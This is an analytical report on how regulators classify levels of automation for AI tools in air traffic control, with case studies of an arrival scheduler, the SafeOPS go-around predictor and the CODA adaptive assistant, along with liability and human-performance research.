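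Detection can turn into decision support in a similar way. A conflict detector checks whether an aircraft's present heading will bring it too close to another. If the software repeats the check for every possible heading and colours the dangerous ones red, the uncoloured headings are a complete set of options. The software has only repeated a level 0 function, but the result is the kind of overview that an enhanced decision-maker uses at level 1.

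What-if functions are ambiguous for a different reason. The airspace manager supplies the idea, and the software calculates its consequences without proposing anything. But the manager uses the result to choose, and EASA's test for 1B is whether the tool helps the user choose a course of action. A broad reading of that test would include what-if functions, but it would also include a good radar display.

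EASA formally settles doubtful cases by having an applicant who is unsure take the higher level, so the maker of the sorted list would have to meet the objectives that start at 1B. That seems fair, because controllers who follow the list need to know when it is unreliable. The maker could avoid those objectives by printing the times beside the aircraft instead, which is less satisfactory because controllers would probably sort the times mentally and land the aircraft in the same order. SESAR's roadmap has no rule for doubtful cases, so two providers with identical tools could report different progress towards the 2035 target.

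LOAT avoids some of this by rating analysis and decision separately, but prediction is hard to classify on it too. The upper levels of its analysis column are written for tools that alert the user when something needs attention. A model that only passes its predictions to another function alerts nobody, even though the whole tool may depend on it.

### An arrival scheduler, function by function

For example, an arrival scheduler for an airport with one runway combines several of these functions. It collects data on approaching aircraft, uses a learned model to predict when each would land, and warns the controller if two will arrive too close together. It proposes a landing order, which the controller can rearrange. Once the controller accepts the order, the scheduler sends the planned times to neighbouring centres so they can slow aircraft early.

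The table rates each function as if it were a separate tool. Again, the ratings are illustrative.

| Function | LOAT | EASA AI level | Master Plan level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects radar tracks, flight plans and wind forecasts | A5 | 1A | 0 |
| Predicts landing times | B5, although it raises no alert | 1A | 0 |
| Warns of aircraft arriving too close together | B5 | 1A | 0 |
| Proposes a landing order | C2 | 1B | 2 |
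| Sends the accepted times to other centres | D4 | 2A | 2 |

On the Master Plan scale, the whole scheduler is at level 2 because the controller acts as a director. Its EASA level depends on how the applicant defines the shared task. If the task is to decide the landing order, the scheduler is 1B. If the task also includes telling other centres, the automatic messages make the scheduler 2A, because the highest applicable level counts. The LOAT profile is (A5, B5, C2, D4) in either case.

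A label of 2A gives no information about the function most likely to go wrong. Suppose the runway needs 100 seconds between landings, and the model predicts that the first aircraft could land at 14:10:00 and the second at 14:10:40. The scheduler keeps that order and delays the second by 60 seconds, to 14:11:40. But the model's wind estimate is wrong, and the second aircraft could actually land at 14:09:40. It now has to lose 120 seconds to stay second. In the opposite order, it would have landed without delay, and the first aircraft would have waited only 80 seconds.

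The controller had full authority over the order but no reason to change it, because the error was in the prediction. It would have helped to show the controller that the predicted time was uncertain. The safety consequences are modest, since the controller still keeps the aircraft apart, but a manager planning for the whole afternoon would be using the same faulty predictions.

The sending function raises the label from 1B to 2A, but it may be the least worrying part. It transmits times that the controller has already accepted, which conventional software can do without machine learning. Since EASA tells applicants to leave out subsystems without machine learning, the scheduler might return to 1B, or to 1A if only the prediction is learned. The same scheduler could therefore be 1A, 1B or 2A, depending on where its maker draws the system's boundaries.

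LOAT has six levels in each of its first two columns, seven in the third and nine in the fourth, which allows 6 × 6 × 7 × 9 = 2,268 profiles. EASA's scale has six levels. Most of the profiles would make no sense in practice, and nobody could write a separate set of duties for each, so some have to be grouped together. A regulator needs a definite answer about which objectives apply, but it could still ask the applicant to state the profile alongside the level, so that readers could see which functions the label covers.

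Lanzi and colleagues argue that regulators should assess systems by the specific functions they perform, including the scope, frequency and criticality of the tasks, rather than by the techniques used to build them. A LOAT profile shows how the work is divided, but not that the scheduler makes hundreds of predictions an hour or that an error usually causes a minute or two of delay. The researchers still recommend the level of automation as a key factor in certification. Their results support that recommendation only if assessors can first agree on the level, which was difficult for some of the most common functions.

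The HUCAN researchers later presented their method and guidelines to an expert group that included EASA, developers and the organisations that would deploy the tools. Lanzi and colleagues report that the experts saw potential for a better-informed way to classify levels of automation and AI for certification. This suggests that the classification problem was still unresolved at the end of the project.

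### Tools with several modes

Another problem is that the level of a tool such as ARGOS can change during a shift. A hypothetical system loosely based on this idea could have three modes. In busy daytime traffic, it proposes instructions and the controller decides (Master Plan level 2). In the evening, it handles the aircraft that the controller assigns to it (level 3). On quiet nights, it separates all the traffic in the sector while one person stands by (level 4).

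The Master Plan is designed to let a system change level. A level 4 system that is about to leave its design limits suggests moving back to level 3 or lower. EASA's AI level, by contrast, stays fixed and reflects the highest mode. The example tool would still be 3A at noon, when its controllers are directors making every decision, even though the published match pairs the director with 2A. The scales can therefore be matched for a single mode but not for the whole tool.

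A fixed level prevents a manufacturer from getting approval based on the easiest mode, while a changing level is more useful to the provider, which has to decide how many controllers to put on duty at noon and at two in the morning. Contissa and colleagues cite 2019 European ethics guidelines under which, other things being equal, a system needs more testing and stricter governance when humans can exercise less oversight. For this system, that would mean the most demanding tests for the night mode and less demanding ones for the daytime mode, but the fixed level doesn't distinguish between them.

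Neither scale rates the six possible transitions between the three modes. Going from director to safeguarder is fairly easy, since the controller already knows the traffic and can choose a calm moment. The reverse is more dangerous. The safeguarder has to take over traffic that another person or system has been managing, usually because conditions have become difficult. A provider could miss this hazard even after testing each mode thoroughly.

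The division of work varies even within level 3. If the controller assigns 12 of 20 aircraft to the system, it decides and acts for those 12 and may do very little for the other eight. If an aircraft from one group conflicts with an aircraft from the other, neither the controller nor the system is responsible for resolving the conflict unless the procedures say who is. The provider's safety assessment would have to supply such details, which the label "conditional automation" leaves out.

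### Who is liable after a handover

Lanzi and colleagues found that automation, especially AI, raises liability concerns for developers, operators and regulators. They considered the risks greatest in concepts where the system switches between full automation and collaboration with a human.

For example, suppose one controller is safeguarding a sector at night when thunderstorms begin to push aircraft off their planned routes. At 02:10 the system suggests moving back to level 3. The controller accepts at 02:11 and starts to work out which aircraft to take. At 02:13 two aircraft pass four miles apart, a mile less than the minimum.

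If responsibility passes to the controller when the suggestion appears, the controller is responsible for a minute before agreeing to the change. If it passes on acceptance, they have had two minutes to understand a sector that the system may have been running for hours. It might be fairest to wait until the controller has a full picture of the traffic, but no recording can show when that happens. The definition of level 4 doesn't settle the question, because it covers only the system's suggestion of the change, not what should happen if the controller refuses or fails to respond.

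The manufacturer may share the blame if the system should have recognised the storm earlier, and so may the provider if it gave one person too much airspace to look after. The authority might have to explain why it accepted the concept without evidence that two minutes was enough. Lanzi and colleagues observe that technology providers usually know more about a model's capabilities, limits and risks than regulators or operators do, and that this imbalance weakens accountability. In the example, perhaps only the manufacturer knew how few storms were in the training data.

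The Master Plan says humans and automation will "share responsibility for ensuring safety and efficiency". This describes teamwork well enough, but it doesn't work as a legal rule because software can't pay damages or lose a licence. A company, an authority or a person must take on the automation's share, and EASA and the FAA already lean towards different choices.

The HUCAN researchers called for clear protocols and timely human intervention. A protocol could establish who had authority at 02:12, but it can't give the controller more time, so the system's warning must be timely as well as the controller's response. The researchers also advise looking for liability problems early in development, when the team can still change the controller's role or choose a lower level of automation.

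### EHRA and the higher levels

A newer SESAR project, EHRA, addresses levels 3 and 4 directly. CORDIS lists it under SESAR's 2025 call for exploratory research, with a coordinator in Cologne. Its description lists gaps in current practice, including the unpredictable behaviour of automation, uncertainty about how regulation applies at these levels, and the lack of standard measures of human performance and safety. The project has not yet published results.

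EHRA plans to produce a method that regulators can use to assess the interface between humans and automation in civil and military air traffic management. The researchers intend to combine legal analysis with models and simulated use cases. They will look for gaps in the rules on liability, licensing, certification and insurance. They also plan to measure how advanced automation affects vigilance, fatigue, workload, situational awareness and cognitive skills, and to identify hazards in supervisory roles. Unlike EASA's levels, the method is supposed to cover conventional automation as well as AI.

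Such measurements could make the handover problem easier to solve. If simulations showed, for instance, that most safeguarders need four minutes to take over a sector of a given size, the provider could require the system to warn them at least that far ahead or limit how much airspace each person oversees. Such a finding would be more useful than the automation level, although it would hold only for similar traffic and similarly trained controllers.

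Licensing may be just as difficult. SESAR wants a controller's competence to depend more on being able to operate the system and less on knowing specific sectors, so that one person can work across a wider area. Lanzi and colleagues concluded from their four cases that authorities should certify highly automated technologies for their specific operational use, which may vary from place to place. The two ideas are compatible while the automation is working, but the safeguarder in the thunderstorm has to separate traffic in one particular sector, possibly one where they have seldom worked without the system. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Exploratory research priorities* include the effect of automation on the controller's role and methods for setting the assurance levels of ground equipment. These two subjects are closely connected for a level 4 system, because the harm a software error can do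 depends partly on whether the person who takes over still knows the sector.

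## SafeOPS: a go-around prediction for tower controllers

SafeOPS, a SESAR project that finished in 2022, developed a model that predicts go-arounds for tower controllers. Its partners included the Technical University of Munich and Germany's air traffic service provider. The project documented the tool in detail, and the tool is close to the boundary between prediction and decision support, which HUCAN later found hard to define.

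In a go-around, the pilots abandon a landing, climb away and usually try again. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm et al., 2022) gives an average European rate of three per 1,000 approaches. Most cause no trouble, but problems can arise when the controller fits a take-off between two landings on the same runway. If the second arrival goes around just after the departing aircraft leaves the ground, both aircraft are climbing from the same runway, and at some airports their published routes conflict.

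The controller may also learn of a go-around late, because pilots fly the aircraft first, navigate second and talk third. Their call can come several tens of seconds after the go-around begins, according to Humm and Abate (2022), in *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*. Some controllers told the project team they would be happy with a fast, reliable signal that a go-around had started. Beller and colleagues concede that this would have been easier to implement, but the project was about prediction, and the workshops suggested that earlier warning could help more.

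### The model

*Time in Advance Go-Around Predictions for Decision Support in Air Traffic Management* (Hernández, Beller and colleagues, 2022) describes separate models for Frankfurt and Munich, trained on airport weather reports and aircraft broadcasts of position and speed from April 2018 to February 2020. An algorithm labelled each approach as a landing or a go-around from the aircraft's later movements. The inputs included ground speed, rate of descent, distance from the runway's centreline, wind, and the number of go-arounds at the airport in the past hour. Another input was specific energy, gh + ½V², where h is altitude, V is ground speed and g is gravitational acceleration. An aircraft that is both high and fast has a lot of energy to lose before it can land.

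After comparing nine models, the researchers chose LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. They made predictions when the aircraft was 2, 4, 6 and 8 nautical miles from the runway. Controllers considered 4 miles the most useful distance because it was the last point at which they could change their plans. At 135 knots, an aircraft covers those 4 miles in about 107 seconds.

A model that always predicted a landing would be right 99.7% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts go-arounds. Precision is the share of alerts that are followed by a go-around, and recall is the share of go-arounds that the model catches. SafeOPS aimed for a precision of about 90%, so that controllers could treat a predicted go-around as almost certain, and accepted a recall of about 20% in exchange.

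### True, false and missed alerts

At a rate of three per 1,000, 10,000 approaches include 30 go-arounds. A model with recall R and precision P correctly predicts 30R of them, misses 30(1 − R) and gives 30R(1 − P)/P false alerts. For Munich at 4 miles, this gives 30 × 0.209 = 6.3 true alerts, 23.7 misses and 0.9 false alerts.

The table uses Frankfurt results from Hernández and colleagues and later Munich results from *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023). Precision is assumed to stay the same at the European go-around rate, which differs slightly from the rates in the two data sets.

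| Airport and distance | Precision | Recall | True alerts per 10,000 approaches | False alerts | Missed go-arounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 2 miles | 88.0% | 34.1% | 10.2 | 1.4 | 19.8 |
| Munich, 4 miles | 87.1% | 20.9% | 6.3 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Munich, 6 miles | 90.9% | 7.8% | 2.3 | 0.2 | 27.7 |
| Frankfurt, 2 miles | 90.7% | 63.5% | 19.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Frankfurt, 4 miles | 89.7% | 42.8% | 12.8 | 1.5 | 17.2 |
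| Frankfurt, 6 miles | 89.6% | 31.5% | 9.5 | 1.1 | 20.5 |

These are very few false alerts. An earlier model, in *Predicting airplane go arounds* (Figuet et al., 2020), caught half of all go-arounds with a false positive rate below 7%. At a rate of 7%, 9,970 landings would trigger almost 700 false alerts, against 15 true ones.

The drawback is that controllers can infer very little from the absence of an alert. When the Munich model raises no alert at 4 miles, the chance of a go-around falls only from 30 in 10,000 to about 24. *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (Beller, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) therefore warns controllers not to base a take-off clearance on the absence of an alert. Controllers would also get little practice with the tool. The Munich data contain about 350 approaches a day, so the tool would raise roughly seven alerts in four weeks across the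 whole airport.

The precision figures are uncertain. The Munich ratios are consistent with a test set of 129 go-arounds, in which 27 of the model's 31 alerts at 4 miles were correct. With so few alerts, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. Hernández and colleagues also split their data at random, so approaches from the same stormy day could end up in both training and validation. The week of the year was the most important input for Munich at 4 miles, which suggests that the model may partly have learned which weeks in the data had more go-arounds, and that would be of little use in a new year.

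The labels also affect the results. Recall at 2 miles fell from 54% to 34% with the refined Munich data set, which has about 7,500 more approaches than the first one but 127 fewer go-arounds.

### What the controllers saw and did

The project showed its predictions on an imitation radar screen, where an aircraft on final approach had a yellow marker that turned red when the model predicted a go-around. Humm and Abate interviewed nine controllers about the display in four-hour workshops. The controllers found percentages hard to interpret and thought they might mistake a number beside the call sign for part of it. Most wanted only a simple alert, as early as possible. A few saw some use in watching whether the probability rose or fell.

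Five controllers then took part in simulations between June and August 2022. In the scenario, visibility was poor and two arrivals were approaching a Munich runway five miles apart, with a departure waiting to take off between them. In the go-around runs, the second arrival abandoned its landing 0.9 miles out, which the controllers had identified as roughly the worst moment for separation. Once the departure was airborne, the controllers had to keep it at least 3 miles horizontally or 300 metres vertically from the second arrival. The researchers scripted the alerts instead of running the model.

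| Alert | Controller's response | When the alert was true | When the alert was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for comparison) | Clears the departure for take-off | Aircraft come within 1.93 miles without vertical separation | Not applicable |
| At 2 miles | No change, as the departure already has its clearance | Much the same: 2.07 miles | Normal landing |
| At 4 miles | Holds the departure on the runway and orders the arrival to go around | More than 1,000 metres of vertical separation; four controller actions instead of six | An unnecessary go-around |
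| At 6 miles | Keeps the departure off the runway and clears the arrival to land | More than 1,000 metres of vertical separation, but a lost take-off slot | Normal landing, but a lost take-off slot |

When the alerts at 4 and 6 miles were true, they clearly helped in this scenario. But the simulations used one set of aircraft weights and speeds, and did not cover human factors such as trust. Most go-arounds don't conflict with a departure, so only some of the six true alerts per 10,000 approaches would help in this way. Beller and colleagues expected one false alert for every six or seven true ones, and left open whether the gain in safety was worth the lost capacity.

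A false alert at 4 miles is also hard to spot in the recordings. The departure is blocking the runway, so the controller has to send the arrival around, and the recording shows an alert followed by a go-around. Anyone monitoring the tool in service would count the alert as correct unless they separated the go-arounds that controllers ordered from those that pilots began. If the manufacturer retrained the model on such recordings, the model would learn to treat its false alerts as correct, which is the reverse of the problem with retraining a conflict detector.

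Controllers could try the new procedures in only a few cases, so Beller, Özer and colleagues later presented a method for testing them in automated simulations, in *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (2024). The SESAR Joint Undertaking calls the prototype's results promising, but says further research must determine whether it is accurate enough to improve safety.

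### Information or decision support?

The SafeOPS team did not classify the tool during the project. Humm and Abate placed it at EASA's Level 1 without choosing between 1A (information) and 1B (help with a decision). The final guidelines suggested 1B because the tool was "aimed at decision support".

There is a good case for 1A, because the red marker gives the controller a forecast about one aircraft without recommending an action. The controller still has to work out whether the departure is in the way and what to do about it. The response varies. In good visibility, with two aircraft of the same wake category, controllers thought they might clear the departure anyway and watch the arrival closely.

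The case for 1B is that the alert matters only if it changes a plan. The simulations support this, since all of the benefit came from the changed decision. The alert at 2 miles was just as correct as the one at 4 miles, but it came too late to affect the take-off clearance and made no measurable difference.

By this argument alone, though, a conflict detector would also be 1B, since nobody wants a conflict alert for its own sake either, and hardly anything useful would be left in 1A. A better test might be how far the alert narrows the controller's choice. A controller alerted to a conflict eight minutes away still has several ways to resolve it. With a departure lined up and an arrival 4 miles out, the controller can either clear the take-off or hold it, and SafeOPS tuned the model so that controllers would believe the alert. In that situation the red marker comes close to advice to hold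 the departure, which makes 1B the more convincing rating. EASA's rule of taking the higher level in doubtful cases also gives 1B.

The level of automation could still change without any change to the model. The table shows four ways of using the same prediction, made when the arrival is 4 miles out. The ratings are illustrative.

| Use of the prediction | Likely EASA AI level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
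| The marker turns red when the departure is already rolling | 1A | The alert is a warning, with little left to decide |
| The marker turns red before take-off clearance | 1A or 1B | The alert suggests nothing, but one response is obvious |
| The screen shows "hold departure" | 1B | The tool recommends an action |
| The software blocks the take-off clearance unless the controller overrides it | 2A | The tool acts, and the controller can overrule it |

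The first two rows could both occur in one shift with the same software. With a wider gap between arrivals, the departure would already be on its way when the second arrival reached 4 miles. Wording can affect the classification as much as timing can. "Go-around likely" is a forecast, while "hold departure" is advice, even though an experienced controller might react to both the same way. A false alert at 4 miles can cause the same unnecessary go-around whether the tool is classified as 1A or 1B.

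The level may also depend on who receives the alert. *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (2024) describes a tool for New York's JFK airport that would alert both pilots and controllers. Controllers mostly respond to a go-around, but pilots decide whether to begin one, so they could take a high probability as advice to abandon the landing.

### What remained unfinished

EASA published its first guidance for Level 1 tools in December 2021, halfway through the project. Beller, Humm and colleagues later compared their work with the guidance and found good agreement for such early research. They had identified the users and their tasks, described how controllers would use the tool, and measured its precision and recall. To check the labels, they inspected a sample of go-arounds by eye and compared monthly totals with a service provider's records.

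They also listed a good deal of unfinished work:

- The team had written no formal requirements for data quality, which they considered the most important task for any further work.
- They had not thoroughly investigated the tool's reliability or carried out a full safety assessment.
- They had done no security or ethics assessment.
- The software had prepared its data only offline, so nobody had shown that it could make predictions during a live approach.
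- The detailed system architecture, including the link between the model and the radar screen, was still missing.

The last item affects the classification, because the level of automation depends on what appears on the screen and when. The safety assessment would also have to cover new hazards. In its own risk analysis, the project found that controllers might become too confident that an aircraft without an alert would land, and that cancelling a take-off clearance could raise the risk of an aircraft running off the runway. It judged both hazards highly unlikely.

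Beller and colleagues recommended adding data quality to SESAR's criteria for judging the maturity of AI projects. This would partly fill the gap that HUCAN later found in SESAR's validation framework.

### SafeTeam's three assistants

SafeTeam, a later EU-funded project with some of the same partners, asked aviation authorities to review three digital assistants. The UK and Spanish authorities contributed to SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), which assigns none of the three an EASA AI level. Each assistant presents the same difficulty in a different form.

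The first assistant forecasts how complex en route traffic will become. The study describes it as a way to improve controllers' decisions, but also as an advisory forecasting tool, for which national authorities have "no dedicated certification pathway". Certification becomes more of a priority once a tool goes beyond advice and has a primary role in safety-critical work, so much depends on whether this tool is only advisory. Its forecasts came without confidence intervals, and it could not detect a gradual decline in its own accuracy, so controllers could come to depend on advice that was getting worse.

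The second assistant warns airline pilots that their approach is likely to become unstable, which is a common reason for going around. It appears to be a clear 1A, since it displays a text message and recommends nothing. The study treats the lack of recommendations as a weakness, and pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to correct it. The developers' discussions pointed towards recommending corrective actions, such as using the speed brakes or changing the flap setting. That would make the tool more useful and probably move it to 1B. Tower controllers, by contrast, had asked for an alert without further information, because an early warning was enough for them to act on.

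The third assistant maps the risk of a drone colliding with other aircraft. Mapping past traffic counts as providing information, but the assistant also proposes alternative routes, which counts as decision support. The map alone could mislead an operator who mistakes an area with little data for one with little traffic, much as a controller might mistake the absence of a go-around alert for a prediction that the aircraft will land.

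For the en route assistant, the study also found a "liability gap". The controller who makes a decision is currently responsible for it, but the authorities thought this might change depending on how the assistant contributes to the decision. The same question would arise if a tower controller ordered an unnecessary go-around after a false alert and the aircraft then came too close to another. If the alert counts as information, the manufacturer can argue that the choice was entirely the controller's, but that argument is weaker if the manufacturer designed the alert so that controllers would treat it as almost certain.

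## CODA: an assistant that changes its level of automation

The Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA) is a research prototype for en route controllers. It takes on more work when it predicts that the controller will be overloaded, and gives the work back afterwards. A SESAR project led by the consultancy Deep Blue developed it between September 2023 and February 2026.

CODA decides when other digital assistants should step in. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) calls it an enabler rather than a tool. The assistants themselves were outside the project's scope. CODA's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) assumes that reliable assistants will exist and that the rules will allow real-time monitoring of controllers' mental states, though neither is certain.

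### How CODA picks a mode

The mode depends on three indices, which *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The traffic index reflects the number of aircraft, their entries and exits, and how their paths converge. The task index counts routine events such as handovers. The mental-state index combines estimates of workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance from sensors, which may include scalp electrodes (EEG) and devices that measure heart activity, skin conductance and eye movement.

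Each index is low (1), medium (2) or high (3), with one value for the present and one for the near future. CODA combines the two values into a score, S = w₁ × present + w₂ × predicted, where the weights add up to 1. The highest of the three scores then determines the mode:

- **Manual:** CODA monitors and informs, and the controller does everything.
- **Proactive-Light:** CODA offers to take over a task and waits for approval.
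- **Proactive-Strong:** CODA takes over a task and notifies the controller, who can veto this.

To prevent rapid switching back and forth between modes, a score must stay beyond a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes, and the threshold for moving up is higher than the one for moving back down. Proactive-Strong also requires a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

CODA may take over only non-critical tasks, such as changing a transponder code or preparing a handover. Whether a task qualifies depends on its purpose as well as its type. A speed change that smooths the flow of traffic may be eligible, but the same change made to keep two aircraft apart is not. The controller continues to handle flights in a suspected conflict.

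The project also considered other responses, such as asking for a sector to be split, which CORDIS mentions in *COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant*. Marsman, Lingam and colleagues report fourteen adaptation strategies in *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*.

### From rising workload to handback

The episode below follows the published rules but uses invented numbers. The weights are equal, and the traffic score is always the highest of the three. CODA raises its level of automation at scores of 2 and 3 after one minute, and lowers it again at scores of 2 and 1 after three minutes.

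| Time of change | Traffic now / predicted | Score | Mode | What happens to a transponder code change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 (start) | Low / medium | 1.5 | Manual | CODA lists it and the controller does it |
| 14:07 | Medium / high | 2.5 | Proactive-Light | CODA offers to do it |
| 14:15 | High / high | 3 | Proactive-Strong | CODA takes it unless the controller objects |
| 14:30 | Medium / medium | 2 | Proactive-Light | CODA goes back to asking |
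| 14:43 | Low / low | 1 | Manual | The controller does it |

The controller can reclaim a task until CODA starts to carry it out. After that, any correction has to go through normal procedures. An early design gave the controller five seconds to veto an action. The two experienced controllers who reviewed the final interface thought this was much too short and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted about five minutes' notice of mode changes.

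In this episode, the controller gets work back as traffic falls, which is the easy case. Suppose instead that an electrode works loose at 14:20, when traffic is at its peak. CODA then has no reliable estimate of the controller's mental state, so under the published rule it leaves Proactive-Strong regardless of the traffic. Read literally, the next rule then drops it to Manual, although Veyrié and colleagues elsewhere allow Proactive-Light without an estimate.

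Less automation is not always safer, though the designers regard stepping down as the conservative choice. The controller would get routine work back at the busiest moment, with no five-minute preview because nobody can predict when an electrode will come loose. The paper also gives no rule for tasks that CODA is already handling when the mode steps down.

The formula also differs from the accompanying text, according to which signs of strain should support a higher mode only when traffic or task load is high. Because the formula uses the highest score, strain alone could trigger Proactive-Strong on a quiet night, and losing routine tasks might make a drowsy controller drowsier. Heavy traffic and a reliable reading are also enough to trigger Proactive-Strong, even if the reading shows that the controller is coping well.

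### The final validation

Four controllers tested the system in a simulator in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025, speaking by radio to people who played the pilots. In one scenario traffic built up gradually, in another it declined, and in the third it had two sharp peaks.

For technical reasons, this prototype delegated whole flights instead of individual tasks. At low autonomy the controller approved each proposal. At high autonomy CODA assigned selected flights to the AI, and the controller could take them back. The design that Veyrié and colleagues describe leaves separation entirely to the controller, but an assistant probably could not manage a whole flight without affecting separation. The results therefore may not carry over to that design.

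The researchers combined physiological measurements, questionnaires on matters such as trust and situation awareness, and simulator logs. Bonelli reports the following results, without figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Reduced |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Safety | Maintained in normal conditions, with fewer conflicts at peak traffic |
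| Operational efficiency | Slight improvement |
| Cost efficiency and en route throughput | No measurable change |

The workload result is disappointing because preventing workload peaks is a large part of CODA's purpose. Bonelli attributes the result to the time needed to learn the system and the need to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. A July 2025 notice (CODA, 2025) had reported an improvement in workload, but it also covered a workshop and a smaller simulation, while Bonelli's account is more specific to the March trial.

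Four controllers are too few to show whether CODA reduces workload. If CODA had no effect, and each controller's workload were equally likely to rise or fall, all four workloads would still fall one time in 16. That is 6.25%, just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance, so a test that only counted how many controllers improved could not have produced a significant result.

EEG gave reliable readings of all the mental states in real time. Predictions of workload and fatigue were reasonable, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little, so the vigilance forecast is of little use for anticipating a lapse of attention. CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out* also acknowledges that unreliable data and discomfort remain problems even with newer sensors. Controllers would have to wear these sensors for whole shifts.

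CODA reached technology readiness level 2 out of 9, which means the researchers had formulated a concept and shown that it might be feasible. The project is still far from validation in a working control centre.

### Three ways to classify it

Suppose a real assistant carries out the code changes in the episode. In Manual mode, CODA would be at EASA's level 1A, since it only provides information. Proactive-Light would be 2A on authority alone, because the assistant acts once the controller has approved. Proactive-Strong comes closest to 2B. On LOAT's scales for deciding and acting, the three modes would be roughly (C0, D0), (C2, D4) and (C4, D6).

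None of these ratings describes the whole episode. The highest applies for only 15 of the 43 minutes, and an average would describe a mode that doesn't exist. The project's own claims vary even more. CORDIS links CODA to goals ranging from level 2 to level 5 on the Master Plan scale used before the 2025 revision, even though the published design hands over only tasks such as code changes.

An authority could classify CODA by its highest level, by each mode separately, or by the rule that switches between them.

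| Basis | Evidence required | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level | Trials showing that controllers can follow and veto Proactive-Strong in peak traffic | Help that never arrives because CODA underestimates the workload and stays in Manual; the return to lower modes |
| Each mode | Separate trials of each mode in the traffic it is meant for | A wrong choice of mode, because the tester chose it; the first minutes after a switch |
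| Switching rule | Checks of the rule's logic, the estimates it uses and the timing of handbacks, including after a sensor failure | Mistakes within a mode, such as a wrong transponder code |

EASA uses the highest level of automation, which focuses the assessment on CODA's most automated mode, even though an overlooked rise in workload causes harm in the least automated one.

Rating each mode separately would help with staffing, but it would not test how well a controller takes tasks back from the assistant. A controller who receives several tasks back at 14:20 may not know which coordination calls the assistant has already made, whereas one who manages well in a 30-minute trial of Manual mode has known the full situation from the start.

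The switching rule is unusually easy to check. Three indices, each with a present and a predicted value, give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and there are 3⁴ = 81 more for when there is no mental-state estimate. Starting from each of the three modes gives 3 × (729 + 81) = 2,430 cases. A computer could test them all, although the timers would need separate tests. Veyrié and colleagues also condense the 729 combinations into a decision tree with at most four questions on any path, so that people can inspect the policy. They collected 215 judgements from controllers, students and project partners about what CODA should do in particular situations. These judgements covered at most 215 combinations, less than a third of the total.

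But a correct rule will still produce the wrong mode if its inputs are wrong. Because CODA uses the highest score, a single false high reading can trigger unnecessary help. A false low reading of mental strain has no effect while traffic or task load is high enough to keep the mode up. It matters when traffic looks moderate and the controller is struggling for some other reason, which is when a mental-state sensor should be most useful. Tests of the rule therefore have to compare the estimates with independent measures of workload, for many more than four controllers.

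The switching rule seems the best basis for assessing what is new about CODA, but it doesn't determine which of EASA's objectives apply. An authority could determine those from the highest level of automation and treat mode switching as a safety function that needs its own evidence. It would still have to test what the assistants do in each mode.

### EASA's treatment of changing task allocation

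EASA lists shared operational authority among the challenges its guidance addresses. CODA shows who holds each task and briefly explains each proposal, which the controller can refuse. This is less than the negotiation EASA expects at 2B, and Veyrié and colleagues caution against treating CODA as a mature 2B system. Under EASA's rule for doubtful cases, CODA would probably still be classified as 2B at all times of day.

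CODA's list of eligible tasks looks fixed, as EASA requires, but a task's eligibility at a given moment can depend on the controller's plans. For example, a controller may deliberately delay an instruction to keep several landing sequences open. CODA would detect only an overdue task and might offer to take it, or take it without offering first in Proactive-Strong. The applicant would have to define eligibility by purpose as well as type, and rely on the veto when the software cannot detect that purpose.

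EASA's practice of leaving out subsystems without machine learning creates a larger problem, because CODA's published switching rule is a set of conventional thresholds. If CODA uses machine learning only to predict tasks and mental states, it is level 1A on a literal reading. The assistants that would act on its decisions are separate products, possibly from other manufacturers. The component that moves authority between human and machine could then have no effect on the AI level of any product.

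### Does freezing the model solve the problem?

If CODA's models and thresholds are frozen, it would presumably count as learned AI under the FAA's definition, no matter how often it changes mode, so the limits that regulators place on learning in service would not apply to it.

CODA still needs evidence about how people work with it, and that evidence can go out of date even if the software stays the same. The task index depends partly on the controller's clicks and other interactions. If controllers learn after six months to leave routine tasks waiting because CODA will soon take them, the index will rise for a reason that was absent from the original tests. Monitoring in service would have to look for such changes, because comparing software versions would not reveal them.

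The thresholds may not stay frozen either. Veyrié and colleagues want thresholds and minimum times to be auditable settings, which would let an authority approve each change. Bonelli hopes that automation will eventually adjust to each controller's personal limits instead of using fixed operational thresholds. A provider could still freeze those limits if it measured them once, before the controller started using the tool. But if CODA kept updating them during shifts, it would be learning in service, even if the models that process the EEG never changed.

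## Experiments on whether the level predicts human performance

Giving a tool more duties because it has a higher level makes sense only if the level predicts how people perform with it, especially when the tool is wrong. Human factors researchers have tested whether it does since the 1990s, mostly outside air traffic control. They usually speak of a tool's degree of automation, which rises when the software does more of a task and when it moves from supplying information to choosing or carrying out an action.

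### The pattern in the laboratory

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm. Participants steered the arm unaided, steered it with a line on the screen showing the correct path, or used an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours with perfect automation and then completed six trials in which it worked correctly. In the seventh trial the coordinates were wrong, and the line led into a table. The autopilot gave the best results in the first six trials but the worst in the seventh. The line alone improved performance over manual control in the first six trials and reduced it very little when the line was wrong.

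Wickens, who helped devise the four functions behind LOAT, calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. A 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch looked for it in 18 experiments from several fields. Three of its four authors, including Wickens and Onnasch, later defended the result in a reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The reply summarises the result as a trade-off in which more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse after a failure and knew less about the state of the system.

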